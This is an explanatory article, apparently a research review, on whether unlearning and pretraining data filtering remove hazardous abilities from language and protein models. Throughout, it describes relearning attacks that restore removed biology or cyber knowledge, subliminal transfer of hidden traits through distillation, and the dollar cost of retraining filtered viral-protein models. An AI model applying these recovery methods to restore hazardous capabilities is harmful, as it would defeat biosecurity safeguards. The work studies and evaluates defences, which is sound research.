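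At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a control trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute and labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. The reduction in labelling is probably more valuable than the reduction in compute, because filtering requires classifying the whole dataset. The compute figure counts training steps, but each distillation step also runs the teacher, which might add a third to the compute per step. On that rough estimate, UNDO would save no compute at the upper end of the range. The developer has also already used compute to pretrain the original model.

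### A test on a real model

The models in these experiments were tiny and weak. The bilingual model's English error of 4.94 means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.7 per cent. For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion weights, and the hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. They unlearned the material with MaxEnt or RMU, then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0, repairing the model on about 300 million tokens of web text, Wikipedia and chat data.

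They tried several relearning attacks with different texts and learning rates. In some, the attacker first shrank the model's weights by 5 per cent, a step borrowed from UNDO, which made a model protected by RepNoise much easier to retrain. UNDO made relearning harder for both unlearning methods and both subjects, but it lowered the score on MMLU, the broad academic test, by 4.88 points on average. Stronger damage lowered the score much more.

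| α | MMLU score after repair (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

At α = 0.6, a setting that worked well in the small models, Gemma did no better than guessing. At α = 0.25, UNDO's trade-off between resistance and general ability was similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues attribute these results to too little repair training. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent of Gemma's original two trillion, whereas repairing the small models at α = 0.6 took about 20 to 35 per cent of their pretraining data. For Gemma, the same share would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. This explanation is plausible but untested. A commenter on the team's forum post called the UNDO results "underwhelming" and guessed that more carefully placed noise could achieve nearly perfect robustness with 1 per cent of pretraining compute. That guess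 is also untested.

### Forgotten pictures

Image classifiers are small enough for researchers to train the proper control, and it is easy to define what a classifier should lose. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, trained a network of about 11 million weights to sort 50,000 small pictures into ten classes. They used several methods to make it unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes, and trained a control from scratch without those pictures.

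They chose unusual pictures because a model that has never seen a particular typical aeroplane will recognize it anyway, so its accuracy on typical pictures doesn't show whether it remembers them. On the unusual pictures, several unlearned models scored about the same as the control, around 50 per cent, which would make the unlearning look successful.

Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the models only on the pictures they were supposed to keep. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50 to nearly 100 per cent in the most vulnerable models, while the control stayed at about 50, so the models must have kept information about the forgotten pictures. Fine-tuning on new pictures of the same kind restored less accuracy than fine-tuning on those the model had originally trained on.

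Rounding the weights did not bring the forgotten pictures back, although it restores text in some unlearned language models. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that language models are more vulnerable because unlearning spreads very small changes over many more weights. A failed rounding attack is therefore weak evidence that an ability is gone.

### Distance from the original

Siddiqui and colleagues explain the recovery by how far unlearning moves the weights. If a model has n weights, the distance between its original version θ and its unlearned version θ′ is

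distance = √[(θ′₁ − θ₁)² + (θ′₂ − θ₂)² + … + (θ′ₙ − θₙ)²]

Forgotten pictures came back most easily after the methods that moved the weights least. The models these methods produced were usually also connected to the original in the sense used for merging, meaning that accuracy stayed high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The control wasn't connected to the original, even though both had started training from the same random weights. Distance from the original weights predicted resistance to relearning better than connectedness did.

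They also tested the idea by deliberately moving models away. One method, Weight Distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes the model on the pictures it should keep. The table compares it with fine-tuning on the same pictures using weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. The third and fourth columns give accuracy on the forgotten pictures before and after the retraining attack.

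| Method | Passes through the data | Before | After | Accuracy on new pictures after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 92.8 |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5 | 61.1 | 90.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 89.6 |

One pass with noise resisted the attack better than a hundred passes with weight decay, but it also made the model worse at its task. Siddiqui and colleagues found this trade-off across their methods. The results also depend on the settings. Another method, which directly rewards distance from the original model, resisted well in the smaller network but became vulnerable when they reused the same settings in a network with about twice as many weights.

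Distance therefore seems to be a useful warning sign, at least among models of one design. It can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying all the weights by a constant moves them far but may remove nothing. A specialist fine-tuned at a low learning rate stays close to its parent, which fits the recovery with little training seen in earlier experiments. But those experiments tested general skills in language models, and Siddiqui and colleagues studied particular pictures in image classifiers.

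Lee takes a stronger view in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account of the project. He thinks a network doesn't store its abilities in separate parts that someone could cut out, so robust removal always takes compute in proportion to how much of the network has to change. In his view, enough damage to the network is necessary but doesn't guarantee success. He suspects that robust unlearning that takes little compute may be impossible with current training methods. JensUn's results are some evidence against this, since a fairly gentle procedure left only about a fifth of the lost facts recoverable, though those were isolated historical facts and not a broad ability.

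### Can a student inherit what its teacher hides?

Distillation can pass on more than the training text appears to contain. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything else. A student fine-tuned on these lists sometimes starts to name the cat as its favourite animal. Knowledge of Korean might similarly pass from teacher to student through English text.

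Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that skills can also be transferred this way. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer thousands of unrelated instructions. When they trained the original Qwen model on 11,000 of those answers, its counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. In a version that changed only part of the network, accuracy reached 59.8 per cent. A student trained on answers from the original model did not improve, scoring 26.6 per cent.

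They also trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a task no model could have met in pretraining. The teacher explained 92 per cent of the variation in the outputs. A student trained on unrelated text explained 38 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student's training data included the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. A student trained only on the finished text learned the answer format but explained none of the variation. Lee and colleagues trained their students on the teacher's full probabilities, which carry more information than the text alone.

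In these experiments, the student and teacher came from the same base model, and there is a mathematical reason why that helps. Suppose both start from the same weights and training moves the teacher by τ. On some unrelated input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jτ. One step of training to close that gap, with squared error, moves the student by

η Jᵀ(Jτ)

The dot product of this step and τ is η|Jτ|², which is never negative. So, to a first approximation, the student's first step never moves it away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. For the translation vector from the earlier example, τ = (0.03, −0.02), if J = (2, 1), the gap Jτ is 0.04, and with η = 0.1 the student moves by (0.008, 0.004). The second weight moves away from the teacher's value, but the student's overall distance to the teacher still falls from 0.036 to 0.033.

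*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a similar derivation for an idealized single step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the original theorem is a local result, so it does not guarantee that later steps keep moving the student in the teacher's direction once the teacher is far from its starting weights. If the student starts from different random weights, even the first step has no such guarantee. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass between models with different bases, and Lee sees this as another reason fresh weights work.

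Later evidence has weakened that condition. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small Pythia models and could vary their random starting weights and order of pretraining text separately. The table gives the share of students more likely than every control student to name the target animal, and their median gain over a matched control. By chance, the share would rarely exceed about 4 per cent.

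| Teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of text only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer through numbers was much stronger when the models shared starting weights, but it also happened when they didn't. When the students learned from the teacher's probabilities, the bear preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in the small models a shared origin gave no consistent advantage. So the claim that hidden traits can't cross between models with different starting weights is wrong.

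That does not overturn Lee and colleagues' result, because a cat-loving teacher differs from an unlearned one. The cat-loving teacher reveals its preference when asked, and it gives animal words higher probabilities even where the text never mentions animals. When Tang, Anand and Paulo removed animal names from the training signal, almost none of the preference passed from a model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million. An unlearned teacher shows little of its hidden ability even on Korean text. The direct evidence also matters more than the theory. The randomly initialized students did not relearn Korean faster than the control, as they would have if much of it had leaked into them. It is still uncertain whether this holds for larger models, since those students had at most about 300 million weights.

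Networks early in pretraining also seem to pick up little from a teacher. Pythia models taken after 2,000 of their 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost no preference from fully trained teachers. This gives only limited reassurance, because a student that starts from random weights moves past that early stage during a full distillation.

The objection applies more strongly to UNDO, because its student begins as a damaged copy of the teacher. Distillation could pull the student's weights back towards those that hold the suppressed ability. This should be more likely when the damage is weak, which fits the finding that robustness rises with α.

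How the student is trained may also matter. Nief and colleagues found that the effect grows and then shrinks as adapters get larger, and disappears when training changes all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no effect from training all the weights in three larger models, but Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer with full training in a small Pythia model. This disagreement is directly relevant to Lee and colleagues' students, which were trained on all their weights.

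Subliminal learning may be a greater concern for ordinary derivatives, which share weights with a capable parent. A company that trains its translation tool on text written by the general model it was derived from might restore some of the tool's arithmetic ability, even if the text contains no arithmetic. The letter-counting result makes this plausible, though the student Dubiński and colleagues used was an unmodified base model, not one that had lost an ability.

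## Language models that never saw the data

A student model can pick up a hidden ability only if its teacher once learned it. Developers can avoid that risk by leaving the relevant text out of pretraining. Such a model is also the control needed for a savings calculation. Estimates of how much text it takes to teach the model the missing subject range from 0.1 million to more than 305 million tokens.

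### How filtering works

O'Brien and colleagues filtered whole documents out of the pretraining data. They had a Llama model list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, then searched the pretraining data for those terms. About 91 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went into training without further review. A classifier, a small model fine-tuned to recognize text related to biological threats, could review the rest using less than 1 per cent of the compute used in training. Their open-book test showed that filtered models can still use dangerous facts supplied in a prompt.

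Their strong filter dropped every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage, which used more instructive and specialized text. The filtered models repeated a small part of the remaining text to match the unfiltered model's total of 550 billion training tokens.

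Dropping whole documents discards harmless text and misses passing mentions of the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from English web pages that quoted a few French phrases. They removed medicine from an educational web dataset, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of the documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77 per cent of all documents contained some medical tokens, so many of the unflagged ones did too.

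To filter single tokens, they labelled each one using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal states into features that people can often interpret. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. Neighbouring tokens with weaker signals also got the label, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They then used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute. It reads text in both directions, because only the context shows whether "virus" is a medical or a computer security term.

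Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the labels. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but does not train the model to predict them. Token removal replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models by training them directly on the forbidden material. They made two passes through WMDP's biology forget set, a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors. They ran the attack four times, twice training all the weights and twice using adapters.

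They measured recovery with factual questions. To keep a model from gaining points by test-taking tricks, they dropped every WMDP question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. In a second, "cloze" test of 1,076 questions, they put each answer after the question on its own and compared the probabilities the model assigned, so the model never saw the options together.

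The filtered models resisted the attack until it ended, and by this measure they lasted more than ten times longer than models protected after pretraining. Restoring the ability with this attack would therefore take at least 305 million tokens.

Retraining on harmless text gave clearer evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the attack with Wikipedia text, which has little to do with biological threats. The models protected by circuit breaking soon regained their scores on the biothreat questions, while the filtered models did not improve. Training on unrelated text often restores a hidden ability, as it did in Doshi and Stickland's RMU model, so the filtered models would probably have improved if they had the knowledge.

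An attack that adds an optimized disturbance to a model's internal states worked better than expected. It raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models general tricks for choosing among options.

An experiment with false information supports the same conclusion. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with wrong facts and mixed the result into the last stage of pretraining, expecting this to make the models harder to retrain. The models did learn slightly more slowly, but the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The documents couldn't have taught the models the correct answers, so some of the score probably reflected familiarity with biological language.

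### A 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered data. They expressed the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. These figures measure how little medicine the filtered models know, not how much compute an attacker would need to restore that knowledge.

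The compute ratios can be converted into model sizes because Rathi and Radford scaled their training data in proportion to the number of weights, so compute grows roughly with the square of that number. An unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute would have about 330 million weights, and one trained with a 7,000th would have about 22 million. The second model would be smaller than any they report training for this comparison, so the 7,000 figure seems to come from extending a fitted line beyond the data, and its exact value deserves little trust.

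After some training on the question format, the largest filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on science and humanities questions outside medicine and biology. In open-ended answers, the token-filtered models produced medical words but seldom used them correctly, and one called bone cysts "a type of bacteria".

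Filtering is much less effective when it starts late. When the developers began masking medical tokens only after 40 per cent of training, the slowdown was about ten times smaller. Training on other text for the remaining 60 per cent did not remove what the model had already learned.

For the retraining test, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. Among models with 1.8 billion weights, document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many, and token removal 13 times as many.

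The same RMU model shows savings of 1 − 1/13, or 0.92, when the token-removal model is the control, but only 0.33 when the document-filtered model is the control. The document-filtered model had probably learned some medicine from text that the filter let through, which made it quicker to teach. It is a poorer control because it can make unlearning look more thorough than it was.

Loss masking fell in between. Those models were never trained to predict medical tokens, but they processed medical text while learning to predict the words around it, and may have formed a useful internal representation of it. Replacing the tokens prevents that but leaves gaps in the text.

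### Training against the subject

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether a model could be made harder to teach than one that had never seen the data. They trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion weights on the same educational web text after removing the most medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of the tokens. They used the most medical quarter of the removed text as negative examples, taking one step of gradient ascent on it after every 50 ordinary training steps. This added about 2 per cent to the compute.

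Gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model. Here the damage stayed limited, perhaps because the ordinary training steps between the gradient ascent steps kept training the general skills. In the model with 521 million weights, suppression during pretraining raised the number of tokens needed for recovery to 13.5 times that of filtering alone, while the same kind of gradient ascent on the same documents after pretraining raised it only to 1.06 times.

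The table gives the number of PubMed tokens that each model with 1.03 billion weights needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text. Each model's original training used about 20 tokens per weight, or 20.6 billion tokens. Each retraining step used 40,960 tokens.

| Treatment | PubMed tokens (millions) | Share of pretraining tokens | Retraining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 0.0005% | 2 to 3 |
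| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 | 0.0007% | about 4 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 | 0.0011% | about 6 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 | 0.010% | about 51 |

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that had already been trained without medical data, so the RMU row measures only what unlearning adds to filtering, which was little. This result does not contradict Rathi and Radford.

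With the filtered model as the control, suppression gives savings of 1 − 2.09/0.10, or about −20, so the suppressed model learned medicine much more slowly than a model that had never been trained on it. Part of the delay may be time spent undoing damage, because suppression had raised PubMed loss by 8.04, compared with only 0.21 for filtering alone. But a high starting loss doesn't ensure resistance, since RMU had raised the loss by 4.05 and that model recovered in four steps.

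The advantage also shrank over a longer attack, in which Glarou and Jaggi continued retraining the largest models for 16 million tokens. By the end, the suppressed model was still worse than the document-filtered one at medical questions, but no worse than the token-filtered one. The 20-fold figure is uncertain because they trained each model only once and used different suppression and token-filtering settings for the largest model than for the smaller ones.

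### Domain loss and factual knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues found that document filtering withstood 305 million tokens of further training, while Glarou and Jaggi undid it with 0.10 million. Most of the gap probably comes from how they measured recovery. O'Brien and colleagues used factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi used the loss on medical text, which can fall before a model learns any facts.

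In an invented sentence from a medical paper, "Patients received 40 mg of the drug daily for 12 weeks," most tokens follow from the style of clinical reports, and only one or two depend on knowing the drug. A model could learn the style of a 25-token text without learning the fact carried by 2 of its tokens. If its loss fell by 0.25 on each of the other 23, its average loss would fall by 0.23, which is about the size of the whole PubMed gap that Glarou and Jaggi had to close after document filtering.

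Their own data support this explanation. For models with 521 million weights, they also measured the loss on the correct answers to medical questions, both before retraining and when the PubMed loss first matched the unfiltered model's. The table shows how much higher each model's loss on those answers was than the unfiltered model's.

| Treatment | Before retraining | When PubMed loss matched |
|---|---|---|
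| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 5.33 | 2.32 |

A gap of 1.54 means that, on a typical question, the model gives each token of a correct answer about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model gives it. After 0.12 million tokens of retraining, the document-filtered model counted as recovered by the PubMed measure but was slightly worse at medical questions than before. The retraining taught it to predict text in the style of a medical journal but taught it hardly any medicine.

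The comparison is also lopsided because only the filtered model was retrained on PubMed, while the unfiltered model had learned from web pages. The same retraining would probably have lowered the unfiltered model's PubMed loss too, leaving the filtered model with a larger gap to close. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining the original model in the same way before comparing the two.

The attacks also used different learning rates. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the rate that restored each model fastest and usually settled on about 0.001 for the largest model. O'Brien and colleagues used 0.00002 throughout, a fiftieth as high. The best rate depends on the model and the optimizer, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a better-tuned attack might have needed far fewer than 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues also say that other attacks would probably do better than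 theirs.

Other differences are harder to weigh. O'Brien and colleagues' models were nearly seven times larger than Glarou and Jaggi's largest and were trained on about 80 tokens per weight, four times as many. They filtered out a narrow subject whose facts are rare on the web, while Glarou and Jaggi filtered out all of medicine, which overlaps with much of what remained.

A third result shows that loss can be a stricter measure when the style is already familiar. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. A model trained without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment needed 92 million biology tokens to match an unfiltered model's loss on biology articles. That is about 2.5 per cent of the pretraining data, and two-thirds of the roughly 137 million biology tokens that the unfiltered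 model had read.

That model already knew how Wikipedia articles read, so most of what it lacked was probably biology. Shilov and colleagues also used large batches. Each step of their attack used about 260,000 biology tokens, more text than the whole recovery used in Glarou and Jaggi's test of document filtering. Some of the 92 million tokens may therefore have been unnecessary.

So 0.10 million tokens is a fair estimate of how much training a filtered model needs to imitate medical prose, but a poor one for answering medical questions. No one has yet measured both in the same model with a well-tuned attack that runs until the model recovers the facts. Question answering is the more relevant measure for misuse, though answering exam questions still falls well short of doing laboratory work.

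### How the cost changes with model size

Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but that larger filtered models need less retraining as a share of their pretraining. Both can be true because the compute slowdown measures how far a filtered model has fallen behind, while the amount of retraining measures how fast it catches up, and larger models learn more from each example.

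Glarou and Jaggi's figures show the second effect. The table converts them into PubMed tokens per million pretraining tokens, assuming 20 pretraining tokens per weight.

| Model size (millions of weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 58 | 71 | 173 |
| 224 | 27 | 40 | 105 |
| 521 | 12 | 17 | 152 |
| 1,030 | 5 | 11 | 101 |

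For document filtering, retraining compute as a share of pretraining compute fell about twelvefold while the model grew ninefold. The number of retraining tokens barely changed, from 0.13 to 0.10 million, a difference of less than one retraining step. Retraining compute rose about 7-fold because a larger model uses more compute per token, but pretraining compute rose about 83-fold. Suppression, unlike filtering, became harder to undo as the model grew, and the number of tokens needed rose from 0.39 to 2.09 million.

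Unlearning with RMU weakens faster than filtering as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's tests, the amount of retraining needed to undo RMU fell more steeply with model size than the amount needed to undo any kind of filtering, even though the RMU models started with a much higher medical loss. Their loss dropped sharply within a couple of retraining steps, while the filtered models improved gradually. If the trend continues, the gap between an unlearned model and one that never saw the data will be wider in commercial models than in these small ones.

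It is unknown whether filtering keeps its advantage in much larger models. Rathi and Radford mention that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few samples that slip through, or from a handful of examples in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues cite work on poisoned training data in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. Larger models would then need more accurate filters to learn equally little about the filtered subject.

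### Gathering an ability into weights that can be deleted

Filtering throws away text that may be useful for other purposes, and it fails on text that nobody labelled. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed training on all the text while controlling where in the network the model stores each subject. In training, an error signal passes backwards through the network and determines how each weight should change. Gradient routing blocks that signal for chosen weights, depending on the text, so that text on an unwanted subject changes only a small part of the network, which the developers later delete.

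With pruning, the developer has to find out where a trained model keeps an ability. Here the developer decides the location in advance.

The method can also localize what a model learns from unlabelled text. In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model so that learning about the word "California" went into a single position of its internal state. Related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position, although the researchers had not routed them. They call this absorption. Once some weights are good at predicting a subject, the model also uses them for unlabelled text on that subject, so training does less to teach the subject to other weights.

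"Gradient Routing" compares its method with filtering on children's stories, using a model with 28 million weights that was supposed to lose its ability on stories mentioning forests or trees. With every such story labelled, filtering made the model most resistant to retraining on 64 of them. With only some labelled, gradient routing did better than filtering, but it also made the model worse at the other stories.

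A larger test used a model with 700 million weights and routed only 20 words connected with virology, such as "influenza" and "genome". Deleting the reserved part raised the loss on WMDP biology text by 1.69 and the loss on general web text by 1.94. After 32 steps of general repair and 20 steps of retraining on two biology documents, the biology loss was still 0.18 above its starting value, and the web text loss was 0.03 above. Some of the damage to the model's virology knowledge therefore remained, but the gap is modest and the attack was very small.

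Shilov and colleagues developed a gentler version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). For the Wikipedia model, it works as follows.

1. They reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology.
2. On articles labelled as biology, the whole network makes the prediction, but training changes only the reserved weights.
3. On a tenth of the other articles, they switch the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
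4. On the remaining articles, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.
5. At the end they set the reserved weights to zero.

In the fourth step, unlabelled biology could leak into the rest of the network. To measure leakage, they trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the model with 64 million weights learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, so 0.7 per cent had leaked. If they had only filtered out the labelled Spanish, the model would have learned from all of the unlabelled text. Larger models leaked less, though the largest was still tiny by current standards.

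They then retrained the Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other articles until they matched the unfiltered model on biology.

| Model | Retraining steps | Biology tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary pretraining | 50 | 13 |
| Filtered: biology articles only | 325 | 85 |
| Filtered: biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 |

With the strictly filtered model as the control, savings are 0.86 for RMU and zero for SGTM. By this measure, RMU left most of the biology knowledge in the weights, while SGTM removed the knowledge even though its model had trained on every biology article.

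Shilov and colleagues checked whether the SGTM model resisted recovery only because it was weaker in general. They compared it with filtered models stopped early in training, at the same general loss. In the later stages of recovery, the SGTM model matched the early-stopped model filtered only for biology. General weakness may therefore explain part of SGTM's slight advantage over that filter, but it is unlikely to explain the sevenfold gap between SGTM and RMU.

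A single SGTM training run gives a developer two models, one with the reserved weights and one without. A hospital or a biosecurity laboratory could use the full version while the public gets the version without them. This restriction only works if the reserved weights stay private, because anyone who has them can put them back and restore the biology knowledge without any training, just as with a detached adapter.

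### Mislabelled text and damage to nearby subjects

All of these methods depend on a classifier. The model learns from any text on the forbidden subject that the classifier misses, and loses something useful when the classifier flags harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues chose to miss as little as possible. According to Shilov and colleagues, the resulting biology classifier caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of those it flagged were relevant.

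Glarou and Jaggi made the same choice. Their threshold removed 99 per cent of medical documents, but about 55 per cent of what it removed was not medical. A more balanced threshold would have left 15 per cent of the medical documents in the training data. False alarms do more harm with suppression, because the model may also be trained against harmless text, so they used a much stricter threshold to pick the negative examples.

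Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels and found that a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, while further errors mattered less. A weak classifier can still work if the developer lowers its threshold and removes far more text than necessary. Large models can learn the removed harmless material from the remaining text, though they do somewhat worse at everything. Some token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered nearly as well as those trained on labels for single tokens.

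Removing medical knowledge from a model harms its biology more than other subjects, because medicine and biology overlap so much. Glarou and Jaggi's largest document-filtered model had a loss on biology questions 0.44 higher than the unfiltered model, compared with 1.01 for token filtering and 0.59 for suppression. Token filtering and suppression had also removed more medical knowledge, so a larger effect on biology was to be expected. On general questions outside medicine and biology, no method raised the loss by more than 0.16.

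Careless implementation can make suppression much more harmful to neighbouring subjects. Optimizers keep a running record of recent gradients. When Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and suppression share one record in their smallest model, the loss on biology papers rose by 25.6. With separate records it rose by 0.57, and the model was just as hard to retrain.

Accuracy tests tend to make the damage look smaller. Rathi and Radford saw only a slight fall on biology questions in their token-filtered model, and O'Brien and colleagues reported seeing no harm to unrelated abilities. Neither result rules out losses in skills that the benchmarks don't cover, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. The Wikipedia models trained without biology articles had a higher loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment than the unfiltered model. SGTM needed about 5 to 6 per cent more compute than ordinary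 training to reach the same general loss, and its performance on neighbouring subjects was between that of the two filtered models.

Filtering the training data did not always make the models harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-removal model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and rarely refused other questions. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

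Filtering works when a subject appears in a small, recognizable part of the data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works better for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, than for tendencies, such as writing toxic text, which a model can show without having learned anything specific. Other teams found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes less resistant to certain attacks than unfiltered models.

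Many of the general abilities that a narrowed product is supposed to lack are even harder to filter out of training data. Lee and colleagues could keep multiplication out of a small model because they knew which training examples contained it. Ordinary web text has arithmetic in recipes, sports reports and shop listings, and nobody has built a large model that handles text normally but was trained without any arithmetic.

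## What recovery costs on openly released models

Viral proteins are much easier to filter out of training data than arithmetic, because protein databases label each sequence with the organism it came from. Filtering has therefore become the usual safeguard for biological models that anyone can download. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, and Evo 2, a genome model, both excluded large sets of viral data from pretraining. Because the weights are open, outsiders can test how much money and time it takes to undo the safeguard.

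### Protein models with and without viruses

A protein language model works much like a text model, with amino acids in place of words. ESM-2, a widely used family from Meta, learns by filling in hidden amino acids. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained new models of this design, with 8 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 50 million protein sequences. At each size they trained one model on all the data and others on filtered data, so each filtered model had an unfiltered one of the same size for comparison. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11 per cent of the sequences), and the broadest removed all viral proteins and anything closely resembling them (4.8 per cent).

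Filtering harmed the larger models most. At 3 billion weights, it lowered the average correlation between predicted and laboratory-measured effects of mutations on viral proteins by 0.124. Precision in predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch when it folds fell by 2.8 percentage points. On non-viral proteins, the prediction error changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, and precision in predicting contacts rose slightly at 3 billion weights.

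Filtering out viral data reduced the gains from model size mainly on viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the mutation score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when Maiwald and colleagues had removed the viral data. On non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. One family of viruses accounted for about 78 per cent of the loss in language modelling at 3 billion weights. The unfiltered models had performed best on this family, so filtering could reduce performance most there.

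To measure recovery, the researchers trained the filtered models on the withheld proteins until they matched their unfiltered twins on proteins that neither had seen. The filtered models had never learned the material, so this is the cost of teaching an ability for the first time. The researchers counted compute in exaFLOPs, or 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. They assumed that an H100, an NVIDIA graphics processor, runs at 34 per cent of its peak of 989 trillion operations a second and rents for $4 an hour. For 24 exaFLOPs, that gives

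24 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 71,400 seconds ≈ 20 hours ≈ $79

The table gives the cost of full recovery at each model size, with dollar figures at the same rates. The ranges arise because the researchers scored the models only every 500 steps or more. The language-modelling figures are for the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover at 650 million weights.

| Model size (weights) | Language modelling: exaFLOPs | Cost | Mutation effects: exaFLOPs | Cost |
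|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 | under 0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1.00–1.50 | under 0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 | $16–23 |

By the same arithmetic, pretraining the largest model would have cost about $19,000, so recovery took between 0.25 and 0.42 per cent of the original compute.

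Maiwald and colleagues report that the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grows with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it shrinks. The results differ partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, while Maiwald and colleagues trained all their protein models on the same 315 billion tokens. Larger protein models learned more from each retraining step, but they also had a larger performance gap to close.

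The growth may also level off. The largest model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as the one with 650 million weights, so retraining it on the same number of tokens would take 17 to 19 exaFLOPs, within the measured range of 14 to 24. If the number of tokens stays at about a billion, cost will rise roughly in proportion to the number of weights. A model a hundred times larger would then cost several thousand dollars to retrain. The researchers suggest that cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but at that rate only a very large model would cost enough to deter a well-funded group.

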